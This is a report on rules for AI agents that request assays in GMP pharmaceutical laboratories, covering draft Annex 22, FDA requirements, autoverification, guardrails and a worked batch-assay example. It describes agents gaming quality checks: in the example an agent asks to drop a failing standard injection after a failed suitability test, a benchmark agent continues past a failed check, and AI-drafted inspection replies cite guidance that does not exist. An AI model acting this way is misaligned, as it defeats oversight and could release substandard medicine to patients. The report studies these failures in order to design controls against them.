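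Reviewing a random 20% of the runs would take under seven hours, but American law does not allow this for tests that support a batch. Section 211.194(a)(8) requires the second person's initials on the laboratory records and makes no allowance for sampling. Software can shorten the ten-minute review by directing the reviewer to the unusual entries within each record. Authorisation beforehand is more flexible, since an approved rule can clear routine requests.

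Even a full review lets errors through. If 1% of the 200 daily runs have a serious fault and the reviewer catches 78% of them, as the reviewer in the planted test did, she will miss about nine faulty runs in a month of 20 working days. A second reviewer with the same detection rate would reduce that to about two, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both have read the agent's persuasive explanation, they are likely to miss the same faults.

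It therefore makes sense to base the agent's limit on the reviewers' time. At ten minutes a run, two people with six hours each can review 72 runs a day, so the gate should stop accepting requests at 72, even if the instruments could run more. If a laboratory bases the limit on instrument capacity instead, its staff will shorten some step of the review to keep up, and the laboratory will only find out later which one.

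### Results that nobody reviews

The strongest counterexample comes from hospitals' clinical laboratories, which test patients' blood and other samples and release huge numbers of results that no person has looked at. In autoverification, software checks each result against fixed rules and sends it to the doctor if it passes them all.

For a potassium result of 4.1 millimoles per litre, the software checks that the analyser raised no error flag and that the day's control samples passed. It also checks that the number is within the range the method can measure and hasn't changed implausibly since the patient's last test. Another check uses the analyser's measurement of how many red blood cells have burst, because burst cells leak potassium and give a falsely high value. If any check fails, the software holds the result for a person.

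*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes 13 years in which the share of results released by software alone rose from 40% to 99.5%. The rules also caught very rare faults, such as an albumin value higher than the total protein, which is impossible because albumin is one of the proteins. A tired person could easily miss that after hundreds of reports. The paper is one laboratory's account of its own system, but autoverification is widespread, and its use makes it hard to defend the general principle that a person must look at every result.

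ISO 15189 (2022), the international standard for medical laboratories, sets conditions for the practice. An agent that decides for itself which runs to request or which results to accept meets only some of them.

| Condition for automatic release | Does an agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The laboratory has specified and approved the criteria, and the staff responsible understand them | No. The laboratory can approve its instructions, but nobody can read off what it will do with a given result |
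| The laboratory has validated the criteria before use | Only in part. Tests measure a tendency, and the same input can produce another output |
| The laboratory verifies them again after relevant changes | Only if the supplier announces changes and lets the laboratory fix the version |
| Staff can identify the results held for a person | Yes, if software outside the agent does the holding |
| Staff can suspend the system quickly | Yes, if the switch is outside the agent and somebody has tested it |

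The difference in the first row is the most serious. An autoverification rule is a short text that a chemist can read, dispute and correct before it affects a patient's result. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the laboratory can find every result released under it. With an agent, the laboratory would have to reconsider the results one by one.

Incentives also differ between hospitals and manufacturers. A patient's potassium doesn't have to pass a specification, and the hospital gains nothing if it comes out normal, whereas a manufacturer with a 95% lower limit gains from a result of 95.1% instead of 94.7%. Autoverification rules can order repeats and dilutions, but only under fixed conditions. An agent that has seen a failing result can look for a reason to test again.

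The hospital example justifies letting fixed, validated rules clear an agent's routine requests without a person reading each one, much as they clear a potassium result. The rule makes the decision, and the agent supplies only the input. The example doesn't justify removing the second person from a drug laboratory, because § 211.194 would require that person's initials even if the rules were perfect.

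## Language models and critical steps

In Europe, draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from some steps, so the dispute over how carefully people must review the models' output may not arise for those steps. The exclusion is in the draft's scope section, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering it. Its wording matters to laboratories planning AI-initiated runs because it might allow the same agent to draft an injection sequence but not to choose a repeat injection.

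### What the draft excludes

The annex covers machine learning models, which get their abilities from training on data and not from explicit programming. A programmed rule that refuses an unapproved retest therefore stays under Annex 11. The scope section of the PIC/S draft sorts applications and models with these terms:

| Term | Meaning in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Has a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity | Software that decides whether an assay result counts |
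| Static | Does not adapt its performance during use by incorporating new data | A baseline classifier that nobody changes after testing |
| Dynamic | Continuously and automatically learns and adapts during use | A classifier that retrains itself each night on reviewers' corrections |
| Deterministic | Gives identical outputs for identical inputs | A classifier that always returns "acceptable, 0.93" for the same chromatogram |
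| Probabilistic | Might not give identical outputs for identical inputs | A language model that answers "repeat" once and "report" the next time |

A model can output a probability, such as 0.93, and still be deterministic in this sense.

The draft annex applies only to models that are both static and deterministic. Under it, firms should not use dynamic or probabilistic models in critical applications. It therefore does not apply to generative AI or large language models, and firms should not use these in critical applications either, even if a person reviews the output.

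Firms may use language models in non-critical applications if adequately qualified and trained people are always responsible for making sure that the outputs suit the intended use. The draft calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop". The rest of the annex is optional for such uses.

The draft excludes language models by name, but this exclusion doesn't follow from its definitions, despite the phrase "following the above." Suppliers normally freeze a language model's parameters before anyone uses it, so the model is static. It can also be deterministic, as researchers at Thinking Machines Lab showed when they got 1,000 matching answers from one prompt. Such a model meets both definitions. Either the drafters assumed that no language model could be deterministic, or they had another reason that the scope section doesn't give.

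Agents are harder to classify under the draft. Drapeau (2026) points out in an opinion article, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, that the word "agent" appears nowhere in it. An agent might keep notes on past runs and read them before each new request. The draft's glossary calls a model static if all its parameters have been finally set, and this agent's model fits that definition. Under the scope section, however, the agent may well be dynamic, because its notes are new data that change what it does. A laboratory could avoid the problem by putting the notes under change control or doing without them.

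"Critical" is the least clear of the terms. ISPE objects that the draft never explains what a direct impact is, and that it sorts a spectrum of risk into two classes. Taken literally, "data integrity" could cover almost any software that writes to a GMP record, including an agent that only types in a sample number. ISPE prefers an international guide that sorts models into three levels. The top level covers models whose predictions are a significant indicator of product quality, such as one that replaces an assay. The middle level covers models that help to assure quality but aren't the only indicator of it, and the lowest covers models that only support development.

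ISPE expects the vague wording to make firms overcautious. It could also have the opposite effect, since a firm that has already paid for an agent has an incentive to call the agent's work non-critical.

### The argument for exclusion

The draft states its rules without giving reasons. Its detailed controls and Drapeau's analysis suggest an argument like this:

1. A firm has to validate a critical function before relying on it.
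2. The evidence from validation applies to later use only if the system goes on behaving as it did in the tests.
3. A language model gives no such assurance, because its output varies, its supplier can change it, and its users don't know what was in the training data.
4. Its errors can be hard to detect, so later checks can't make up for the missing assurance.

Nearly everyone agrees that critical functions need validation, but people disagree about what the firm should validate. Drapeau compares the problem to an aseptic process simulation, in which staff at a sterile plant run a normal filling operation with a growth medium instead of the product. A failure counts against the room, process and people together. He would likewise qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one defined task, against criteria set in advance.

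This is a sensible way to think about a reviewer and a model working together, but it requires many tests. Four reviewers and three tasks make twelve combinations. If each combination needs 40 planted faults, the laboratory has to prepare and score 480. By Drapeau's own criteria, it also has to reassess all twelve combinations after a material update from the supplier.

### Whether behaviour has to be identical

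A procedure can meet the demand for stable behaviour without giving identical results every time. Drapeau notes that laboratories already validate procedures that vary, such as a potency assay that uses living cells. They measure the variation, set acceptance criteria and check each run. A firm could treat a language model's variation the same way.

Determinism also doesn't guarantee correct answers. A rule with the wrong limit gives the same wrong answer every time. And determinism guarantees the same answer only for identical inputs, which are rare in practice because each request has its own date and sample number. A deterministic model could accept a baseline for batch 12 and reject the same baseline for batch 13, just because the different digit changed its calculation, and still meet the draft's definition. The laboratory therefore has to test any trained model to see whether such irrelevant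 details affect its answers.

Determinism does make testing cheaper. Each test case needs only one run, and if the model fails a case, it will keep failing until somebody changes something. Suppose instead that a language model gets one particular case wrong in 2% of calls. A single run will probably miss the error. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the laboratory needs $n$ runs, where

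$$0.98^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge 149$$

For 500 test cases, that makes 74,500 calls. Software can send them overnight and, if the outputs are structured, score them too. So variable output is a reason to test much more, and perhaps to avoid the model where software can't score its outputs, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban.

### Supplier changes and unknown training data

The usual way to address worries about supplier changes is to pin the version, so that the laboratory always calls one fixed release of the model. This works well if the laboratory runs the model on its own server, because it can hash the parameter file and check before each session that the hash has not changed. This check would largely satisfy clause 10.2 of the draft, on detecting unauthorised changes.

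Pinning only partly solves the problem for a rented model, because its hidden instructions and filters can still change. Drapeau calls a change-control trigger that the firm can't observe "a hope" and expects contracts to end up covering the matter. A laboratory could also send the same test requests every morning and compare the answers with those from validation. That would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one. The objection about supplier control therefore applies specifically to renting a model.

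Clause 6.1 of the draft calls for test data that played no part in developing or training the model. Without such data, a high score may only show that the model is reproducing answers from its training data. Drapeau argues that firms can't prove the test data is independent when the model was trained on a vast collection of web pages they can't inspect.

He calls this "unprovable", which seems too strong, since the same clause suggests capturing test data after training is complete. Chromatograms that the laboratory records in November can't be in the training data of a model that the supplier froze in June, provided the June date is reliable. But once the laboratory has sent its test set to a rented model, the supplier may have a copy and may train the next version on it. The laboratory then needs a new test set for each version, a contract that forbids such training, or its own server.

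Drapeau also worries about documents that are functionally identical to ones in the training data. A new deviation report can closely resemble thousands of old ones, so a good score may partly measure recall. That does little harm if the everyday work is just as repetitive, but it matters for unusual cases, where recall won't help and the firm most needs the test to be informative.

Under Clause 8.1, the system should also record which features of the test data contributed to a decision. For simpler models, techniques such as SHAP do this by estimating how much each input contributed to the output. For a language model, rerunning the model with the failing 94.7% changed to 99.8% comes closer to meeting this requirement than the model's own explanation does. But each rerun tests only one influence, which someone must already suspect.

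### Errors that look right

A failing pump usually shows up in the pressure record, but a language model's invented reason for a repeat can read as fluently as a true one. Drapeau stresses that the probability a model assigns to its words isn't an estimate of whether they are true. A threshold on that probability would therefore be a poor way to find doubtful cases.

Drapeau counters that people vary too. Two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same chromatogram, and so can one analyst on different days. Under GMP, laboratories manage this variation by defining responsibilities, training people, monitoring their work and naming somebody to answer for each decision, rather than by requiring analysts to be deterministic.

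The comparison is fair only up to a point. Analysts tend to make different mistakes, which is why a second person is useful, but if a firm uses one model at ten sites, an error in the model affects all ten.

Pharmaceutical Online describes a deviation tool that shows how such an error can persist. The tool rated a packaging site's deviations too low because it had been trained on a sterile site's data. Determinism would not have helped, since the tool would have repeated the same wrong ratings. The client responded by requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

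That restriction is a simple guardrail, a control that limits what goes into a model, what comes out or where people may use it. Guardrails are the main response to the claim that a language model's errors escape detection. They work well for some errors, such as a sample number that doesn't exist or a retest that nobody approved, but software can't tell whether "the column was probably overloaded" is true.

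The argument for exclusion holds for only some of a language model's outputs, which suggests that a rule should depend on the step as well as the technology. A categorical exclusion is still more practical in one respect, because an inspector can apply it in a minute, whereas a risk-based rule requires her to assess a long justification from a firm that wants approval.

### Europe's reconsideration

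The drafting group has roughly 1,300 comments on the annex to consider, and many call for a risk-based approach. ISPE wanted the final text to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if firms evaluate them rigorously. Trade associations repeated the request at a meeting in February 2026. The regulators replied that they had no current position on the points industry raised, according to EMA's notes (2026).

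By May the direction was clearer. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group responsible for the annex. Cuddy said the drafting group had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how the model affects product quality and patient safety, and how firms can reduce the risks.

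EMA then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed review by the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the event page, lists the questions it put to experts. Several concern guardrails:

- How reliably can they prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations?
- When a guardrail fails or detects uncertainty, what makes sure that somebody acts before the problem affects GMP work?
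- How much human oversight is still necessary when guardrails are in place?
- How can guardrails stay effective when the model underneath them changes?
- What evidence, such as stress tests and analyses of failures, would show that they are reliable?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough?

EMA also asked when guardrails become so burdensome that a firm shouldn't use the model, and how to manage the risk of deficiencies that are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. In an AI-initiated run, an obvious candidate for such a deficiency is a repeat test that replaces a true failing result with a passing result obtained by chance. The final result looks normal, but the patient gets a weak medicine.

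Drapeau infers that regulators wouldn't hold such a workshop if they had no intention of reconsidering the technology, though he calls this his own reading. It is plausible, but the questions about limits suggest that EMA may keep the exclusion for some decisions and drop it for others. The open session was also a partial source of evidence, because speakers from three industry bodies (EFPIA, PDA and ISPE) were to lead all six topics, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). However, EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

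In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. The later date fits the inspectors' plan to send a text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, since publication has to follow. EMA expected a report from the workshop but doesn't appear to have published one. The July 2025 text is still the only public version of the annex.

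The annex is the only European text on the subject, but others may follow soon. The June minutes include a call to discuss aligning the annex with forthcoming guidance on good machine learning practice. The proposed Biotech Act would also require EMA to write guidance on AI in several areas, including manufacturing.

### The American position

The FDA was only an observer in the drafting of Annex 22, according to Drapeau, and American rules contain no equivalent exclusion. The existing regulations apply, and Arnold & Porter describes AI as a GMP control that a company must justify, govern and defend like any other.

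| | European draft | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in a critical step | Firms should not use one | No specific ban, but the drug regulations apply in full |
| Language model in a non-critical step | Allowed, with a qualified person responsible for the outputs | No separate category in the drug regulations |
| Static, deterministic model in a critical step | Allowed after testing under the annex | No specific rule |
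| Review of individual outputs | Depends on how critical the process is and how well the firm tested the model | The quality unit must clear any output of an AI agent, according to the Purolea letter |
| Status | Unfinished draft | Binding regulations, plus a letter to one firm |

The United States is not more permissive than Europe in every case. A European firm could let a well-tested static classifier work in a critical step without a person checking each output, while an American firm might have to clear even an agent's minor recommendations. According to National Law Review, the FDA's drug center published a list of guidance planned for 2026, some of which might help settle how much review is enough.

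The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI proposes seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible in a "context of use", meaning a defined role in answering a defined question. The assessment becomes more demanding the more the model influences the decision and the more harm a wrong decision would do. ISPE wants EMA to consider this kind of graduated approach. An agent has little influence if it drafts a sequence that software and an analyst then check. It has much more if its new baseline goes straight into the assay, where a wrong decision could lead to the release of a bad batch.

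Drapeau still called the guidance a draft in August 2026. It covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about drugs, so it could apply to a model that a firm describes in a drug application as part of its manufacturing controls. An agent that requests extra assays under a firm's internal procedures would probably not appear in an application, so for most AI-initiated runs the guidance is useful for reasoning about risk but not as a rule.

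In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and life cycle management, according to EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which reprints the list from an FDA notice. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* explains that the principles extend to manufacturing but aren't binding law. None of the ten headings divides models into deterministic and probabilistic. EMA has thus endorsed a list that emphasises risk and use, while its own inspectors' draft still sorts models by type. A ban can also be risk-based, but the draft should then explain which risk it addresses.

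### Six steps in a chromatography laboratory

The draft doesn't list critical steps, so a laboratory has to classify its own. One useful test is what a wrong output could change before something independent of the model would catch it. The classifications below apply that test to the July 2025 wording, and an inspector could disagree with some of them.

| Step | What a wrong output could do | Critical? | Possible role for a language model |
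|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering samples | Use up the wrong retained sample, or miss a test that is due | Usually not, if software compares the order with the approved programme | Draft the order |
| Drafting a sequence | Assign a result to the wrong batch | Not while it is only a draft | Draft the list for checking |
| Choosing a repeat injection | Give a failing sample another chance to pass | Yes | None in the choice |
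| Changing integration | Change the reported result | Yes | None in the change |
| Judging suitability | Count a faulty run, or discard a valid failing one | Yes | None |
| Writing a script that the firm then freezes and validates | Put the same error into every run | Running the script is critical; writing it arguably isn't | Write the first version |

Ordering a sample is mostly clerical work when the stability programme already lists the test, but for an extra test, the agent's choice of batch determines which problems the laboratory can find. Also, if the agent uses the last retained tablets of batch 12 on an unnecessary assay, nobody can later retest that batch from retained stock. The laboratory could have the software reserve a minimum quantity that only the quality unit may release.

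When a language model drafts a sequence, the drafting step is critical if the draft goes straight to the instrument. As long as software compares each line with the approved request and an analyst checks the vials, a wrong line should only cause a delay. Dropping those checks because the drafts have been good for six months makes the step critical, even though the model is the same.

The draft gives little support for letting an agent recommend a repeat injection, even if a supervisor makes the decision. Clause 3.3 covers a model that only gives input to a person's decision, which implies that giving input counts as use. A language model that recommends a repeat would then be taking part in a critical step. Drapeau, by contrast, concludes from clauses 3.3 and 10.5 that human review is the solution for language models. But those clauses belong to an annex that applies only to static, deterministic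 models, so under the present text they can't permit a language model in a critical step.

A language model's task is easier to defend when it is further from the decision. Drapeau contrasts determining the probable root cause with retrieving and summarising closed deviations that may be related, for a person to investigate. After an assay fails, an agent could similarly list earlier failures of the same method. That list can still mislead the investigator by omitting a failure, so an ordinary database search should accompany it.

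A language model might flag baselines for an analyst to examine during integration, without seeing the specification or removing anything from her usual list. There is little reason to use one for suitability checks, since comparing a relative standard deviation with 2.0% is arithmetic.

### A script that the firm freezes

The use in the last row of the table is probably the most promising. A language model writes a program once, people review and test it, and the laboratory then runs the fixed program without the model. The program is explicit code, so it comes under Annex 11 and not Annex 22. It gives the same output for the same input, and a chemist can read it. The draft doesn't specify whether writing software for a critical step counts as using a model in that step, but it would be odd to ban a program the firm has validated because a language model wrote its first version.

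Freezing the script doesn't make it right. Suppose the model writes a suitability check for five standard injections with peak areas of 1,460, 1,480, 1,500, 1,520 and 1,540. The mean is 1,500, and the squared differences from it add up to 4,000. The standard deviation for a sample divides that sum by $n - 1 = 4$, but the script divides by $n = 5$:

$$\text{correct: } \frac{\sqrt{4000/4}}{1500} = 2.1\% \qquad \text{script: } \frac{\sqrt{4000/5}}{1500} = 1.9\%$$

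With a limit of 2.0%, the run should fail, but the script will pass it every time. The error is easy to find because one test with a known answer near the limit exposes it, and it won't return by itself after the correction.

The person who plans the tests should calculate the expected answers independently. If the same model writes both the script and the tests, it may divide by five in both, and the tests will pass despite the error. Clause 5.6 of the draft discourages firms from generating test data or labels with generative AI. The clause concerns tests of trained models, but the same caution seems to apply equally here. To keep the script frozen, the laboratory must also deny the agent that uses it permission to edit it.

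### A model proposes, a check decides, a person signs

A common proposal for steps that need a new choice each time is to divide the work. The model produces a structured request. A deterministic check compares it with conditions the laboratory approved beforehand and returns a pass or fail result. A person with the right authority then reads the request and the result, and may refuse any request but sign only one that passed.

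This arrangement answers much of the case for exclusion. Only the check has to keep behaving as it did in validation, and it can do so even if the supplier replaces the model. The signature also provides the human clearance that the FDA asked Purolea for. EMA's workshop questions show that the regulators haven't settled whether the arrangement makes the model's part non-critical.

The division fails if the model supplies the facts that the check relies on. Suppose an agent copying sample weights from balance printouts enters 100.0 mg when the printout reads 100.5 mg. The check accepts any weight between 95 and 105 mg, so it accepts the entry. The assay divides by the sample weight, so the error raises a result of 94.7% to just over 95.0%, and the tablets pass. The check should have read the weight directly from the balance.

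It also fails when a step has no rule to apply. Software can confirm that an investigation exists, but not that its conclusion is sound. The reviewer is then the only control, and the row of passed checks on her screen may encourage her to sign. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers, under realistic time pressure, can spot an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, an altered fact, or a model that has gone beyond its intended use. A laboratory could build its planted requests around these failures, and should concentrate on faults that the software can't catch.

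The check also does not control which requests the model makes, so someone still has to review them as a group. This review includes looking for investigations that an experienced analyst would have started but the agent never proposed.

The arrangement works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A trend in twenty assays may be hard to notice but takes a minute to confirm, and comparing a drafted sequence with the request is quicker than writing the sequence. Checking is not much easier for the integration of overlapping peaks. If a chemist could write a rule that reliably recognised the right baseline, the laboratory could use that rule to draw the baseline and would hardly need the model.

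## One assay followed from request to decision

The tablets, people, times, limits and software versions in this example are invented. A laboratory must assay batch 31 of a tablet before the quality unit can release the batch. The method requires six injections of a standard at the start of the run, with a relative standard deviation of at most 2.0%. The tablets must contain 95.0% to 105.0% of the labelled dose.

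The laboratory records every step in a single log, which even a well-instrumented research laboratory may not have. Liu and colleagues say they still need to create a single event log covering sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions.

### The request and its approval

At 08:58 an agent reads the list of tests due in the laboratory information management system (LIMS), finds batch 31 and submits request 5201. The gate checks four things:

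- Method: version 4 is the current approved version.
- Sample: batch 31 is on the list and has no assay result yet.
- Instrument: chromatograph 3 is qualified and free.
- Authority: the agent's account may request this test.

All four pass. Because the gate has matched the request to the list, the laboratory can cite the list as the reason for the run. Rossi, the analyst, compares the vials in the tray with the sequence and approves the request at 09:20.

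### Six standard injections

The peak areas are 1000, 1004, 998, 1051, 1002 and 997. Their mean is 1008.67, and the squared differences from it add up to 2183.3, so

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{\sqrt{2183.3/(6-1)}}{1008.67} = \frac{20.90}{1008.67} = 2.07\%$$

The verdict is fail. PMDA's *Chromatography*, which appears to be a draft English text of the Japanese Pharmacopoeia's chapter, gives this formula with $n-1$ as the divisor. Dividing by 6 instead would have given 1.89%, a pass. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, prefers fixed checks to a model acting as judge because readers can re-derive the verdicts, as they can here from the six areas.

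The 2.0% limit is illustrative. For a drug substance that may contain up to 102.0%, a table in the Japanese text allows at most 0.85% over six injections, but that table doesn't cover tablets.

The chromatography data system (CDS) stops the sequence before it injects any tablet solution. Under the PMDA text, sample analysis is acceptable only after the laboratory has shown that the system is suitable.

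### The request to leave one out

Two minutes later the agent asks to exclude the fourth injection. The other five have a mean of 1000.2, and their squared differences add up to 32.8:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{\sqrt{32.8/(5-1)}}{1000.2} = 0.29\%$$

The request has some statistical support. The fourth area lies 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, and Grubbs' test, a common outlier test, flags anything beyond 1.89 in a set of six at the 5% level. But under FDA guidance, a laboratory can't use an outlier test to invalidate a chemical result.

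If the laboratory calculates the assay from the same standards, excluding the injection would also raise every tablet result by about 0.85%, because the standards' mean area would fall from 1008.67 to 1000.2. A batch at 94.7% would become 95.5% and pass. Here the agent can't have been trying to make a failing batch pass, because nobody has a tablet result yet. If the samples had already been run, a reviewer could not rule that out.

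"All the standards except the fourth" is a filter on the data. *MasterControl Seventeen Every Time* (2026) proposes fixing such choices in policy and code, and argues that an agent free to choose its filters is "designing an analytical procedure at request time". That description fits this request because the approved method has six injections and the agent's version has five.

An agent may also recognise a failed check and carry on. In one run of a factory case in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, the agent wrote that its study had not established a reliable measurement system, then ran four analyses that this failure had ruled out. It took the right route in another run of the same case, so its written conclusion is a poor substitute for a gate.

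The laboratory's gate refuses the exclusion and writes this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 5202: exclude injection 4 of run 140 from the suitability calculation |
| Requester | The agent, model version M-4.2, following the fail verdict on run 140 |
| Stated reason | "Injection 4 is a statistical outlier" |
| Rule and version | Exclusion rule, version 2 |
| Unmet condition | No approved investigation of run 140 |
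| Time | 10:33:08, UTC+1 |
| Reply to the agent | Stop. A supervisor must respond |
| What followed | Investigation 77 opened at 10:50; no further request from the agent |

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a similar gate, which applies a fixed rule to the command, its settings and the state of the database, then allows or rejects the command. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and may plan again. If that gate crashes, the software lets the command through to avoid blocking legitimate work. This laboratory's system has to block the exclusion if its gate crashes, because a delay does much less harm than a wrong assay.

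### Looking for a cause

Meyer, the supervisor, opens an investigation. *Questions and Answers on System Suitability Tests (SST)*, from ECA, a European GMP training organisation, calls for one after the first failed suitability test, without waiting for a second or third. It distinguishes this from an out-of-specification investigation, but says the distinction changes if the laboratory has already run some or all of the analysis. ECA acknowledges that the answers are one speaker's opinion, though this answer relies on FDA guidance.

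Meyer first checks when each peak arrived. Five took 6.00 minutes, but the fourth took 6.31. If the pump slows, a peak arrives late and takes longer to pass the detector, which increases its area. The fourth peak was about 5% late and 5% too large, and the pump's pressure record dips at the same time. All three observations fit a brief drop in flow of about 5%.

Meyer also injects the standard again from the same vial and gets an area of 1001. The FDA guidance allows this but warns that brief faults are difficult to prove. One more normal injection adds little, since five of the original six were normal too, and the late peak is much better evidence. The WHO guide discourages injections outside the planned set, so she follows an authorised procedure, uses only the standard solution and stores the result with the failed run.

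An engineer replaces a sticking valve in the pump. Passing a suitability test used to be enough after such a repair, but ECA reports growing concern that this test can miss faults, and recommends a test of all the instrument's components, for example with caffeine. The engineer runs the recommended test, and the instrument passes.

The fault may also have affected earlier work. Under the FDA guidance, a laboratory should identify the cause before deciding whether to use data that predate the suspect period. Meyer therefore checks the arrival times and pressure records of the previous week's runs on chromatograph 3 and finds no similar shift.

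### Whether the cause justifies the exclusion

Excluding injection 4 seems much easier to justify with a documented cause. But under FDA guidance, data from the suspect period should not be used, and that period arguably lasted until the repair. Injections 5 and 6 would then be suspect too, leaving only the first three usable.

Those three injections don't meet the method's requirement of six, and according to ECA the laboratory should define the suitability test before sample analysis starts. An analyst could still argue that they are enough, because their relative standard deviation is 0.31% and the pharmacopoeia's definition of repeatability requires only "a consecutive series" of at least three injections. The agent's five are not consecutive, so they don't meet even that definition.

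The definition should be the same in the United States and Europe, because the Japanese chapter marks any text that differs and this passage has no mark. USP (2021) adopted the harmonised chapter, effective 1 December 2022.

None of these texts expressly bans excluding a standard injection when the cause of the problem is proven. A method might reasonably allow exclusion for an empty vial, for example, if it specified this in advance. A pump fault is different because the suitability test is meant to find such faults.

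### The rule for a new run

The laboratory has a written rule for repeating a failed suitability test. Its five parts have unequal support:

| Part of the rule | Closest support | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inject no samples after a failure | PMDA and WHO | Strong: the harmonised chapter requires it |
| Investigate the first failure | ECA and FDA | Good: the FDA wants the cause identified; the timing is ECA's advice |
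| Repeat all six injections, with the same limit | PMDA and ECA | Good, but partly an inference |
| Keep the failed run in the record | FDA | Strong: complete data are a legal duty |
| Allow one new run per approved investigation; after a second failure, take the instrument out of use | None of these texts | The laboratory's own choice |

On the fourth part, RAPS's *FDA adds new Q&As to lab controls section of CGMP* reports that the FDA's published answers require even obvious errors to stay in the record. The last part is based on the FDA's advice to set the number of retests in advance, but that advice concerns samples, not standards.

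The limit of one new run matters most when Meyer finds no cause, because a second pass is weak evidence that an intermittent fault has gone. Suppose the valve sticks at random in one injection out of 20. A new set of six standards will escape the fault 74% of the time, because $0.95^6 = 0.74$. If ten sample injections follow, the fault has a 40% chance of affecting at least one. An affected tablet solution at 94.7% would read about 99.5%.

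The rule deals with this by requiring an explicit "no cause found" entry, a full instrument check, and a standard after every second sample. The FDA guidance doesn't prescribe these measures, and a cautious quality unit might prefer to move the assay to another chromatograph.

In this case, the cause has been found and repaired. Adeyemi, from the quality unit, approves the investigation and authorises one new run, which Rossi requests.

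### The complete record

Times are UTC+1, and "next day" marks the following morning. Each link leads to the stored original.

| Entry | Time | Actor | Action | Verdict or reason | Link to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:58 | Agent, model M-4.2 | Requests assay of batch 31 (request 5201) | Stated reason: release test due | Tool-call log 5201, with the LIMS list as read |
| 2 | 08:58 | Gate, rules version 6 | Checks method, sample, instrument and authority | Pass on all four | Gate log 5201 |
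| 3 | 09:20 | Rossi, analyst | Checks vials and approves request 5201 | Approved | Signature, sequence 88 |
| 4 | 10:31 | Suitability check, version 3 | Calculates RSD of 1000, 1004, 998, 1051, 1002, 997 | Fail: 2.07%, limit 2.0%. Sequence stopped before any sample | Run 140, six signal files |
| 5 | 10:33 | Gate, rules version 6 | Refuses request 5202 from the agent, model M-4.2, to exclude injection 4 | No approved investigation of run 140 | Refusal record and tool-call log 5202 |
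| 6 | 10:50 | Meyer, supervisor | Opens investigation 77 | Suitability failure | Investigation 77 |
| 7 | 11:40 | Meyer | Reinjects the standard | Area 1001, at 6.00 minutes | Run 141 |
| 8 | 13:10 | Meyer | Records the cause, repair and check of earlier runs | Flow fell about 5%; valve replaced; instrument check passed; earlier runs unaffected | Pressure records, repair report |
| 9 | 13:30 | Adeyemi, quality unit | Approves investigation 77 and authorises one new run | Repeat rule, version 2 | Signature |
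| 10 | 13:35 | Gate, rules version 6 | Checks Rossi's request for the new run (5203) | Pass; authorisation used | Gate log 5203 |
| 11 | 14:50 | Suitability check, version 3 | Calculates RSD of 1001, 999, 1003, 998, 1000, 1002 | Pass: 0.19% | Run 142, six signal files |
| 12 | 16:10 | Assay check, version 5 | Compares 99.1% with 95.0% to 105.0% | Pass; closing standard also within its limit | Run 142, sample and closing standard files |
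| 13 | 09:15, next day | Novak, second analyst | Reviews the original data of runs 140 to 142 | Accepted | Signature |
| 14 | 11:00, next day | Adeyemi | Decides on the batch after reviewing all its records | Released | Batch record 31 |

### An inspector's six questions

A year later an inspector asks about batch 31. The quality unit answers from the table, because having the agent draft the answers would be risky. *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses*, from the British regulator MHRA, warns about such drafts. The MHRA has received AI-drafted responses that refer to MHRA guidance that doesn't exist, according to a passage quoted in RSSL's *Pharmaceutical regulatory roundup*.

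1. Who asked for the assay, and who allowed it? The agent asked (entry 1), and Rossi approved the request after checking the vials (entry 3).
2. Why did the laboratory start the assay twice? The first run failed its suitability test at 2.07% (entry 4). Adeyemi authorised one new run after Meyer found a pump fault (entries 8 and 9).
3. Did anyone know a tablet result before abandoning the first run? No. The sequence stopped before any sample (entry 4), and the inspector can confirm that run 140 contains only six signal files, all from the standard.
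4. Did anyone try to get round the failed test? Yes. The agent asked to exclude injection 4 two minutes after the failure, and the gate refused (entry 5).
5. Had the laboratory tested the version of the model that made those requests? Both requests came from M-4.2 (entries 1 and 5), so the inspector can look for that version in the validation report.
6. What supported the release? The new run passed its suitability test, the tablets assayed at 99.1%, and Novak reviewed the original data, including the failed run, before Adeyemi's decision (entries 11 to 14).

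If entry 5 and the refusal record behind it were removed, the inspector could still get answers to the other five questions, but not to the fourth. The log would go straight from a failed test to a supervisor's investigation, so an honest reader would probably answer it "no", which is wrong. The request numbers would jump from 5201 to 5203, but in a busy laboratory the missing number could easily belong to a request for another batch.

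If entry 5 is restored but the model version is removed from both places where it appears, the inspector can still see that the agent tried to exclude an injection but can no longer answer the fifth question. Nothing would connect the validation report to these requests, even if the report covers M-4.2 thoroughly.

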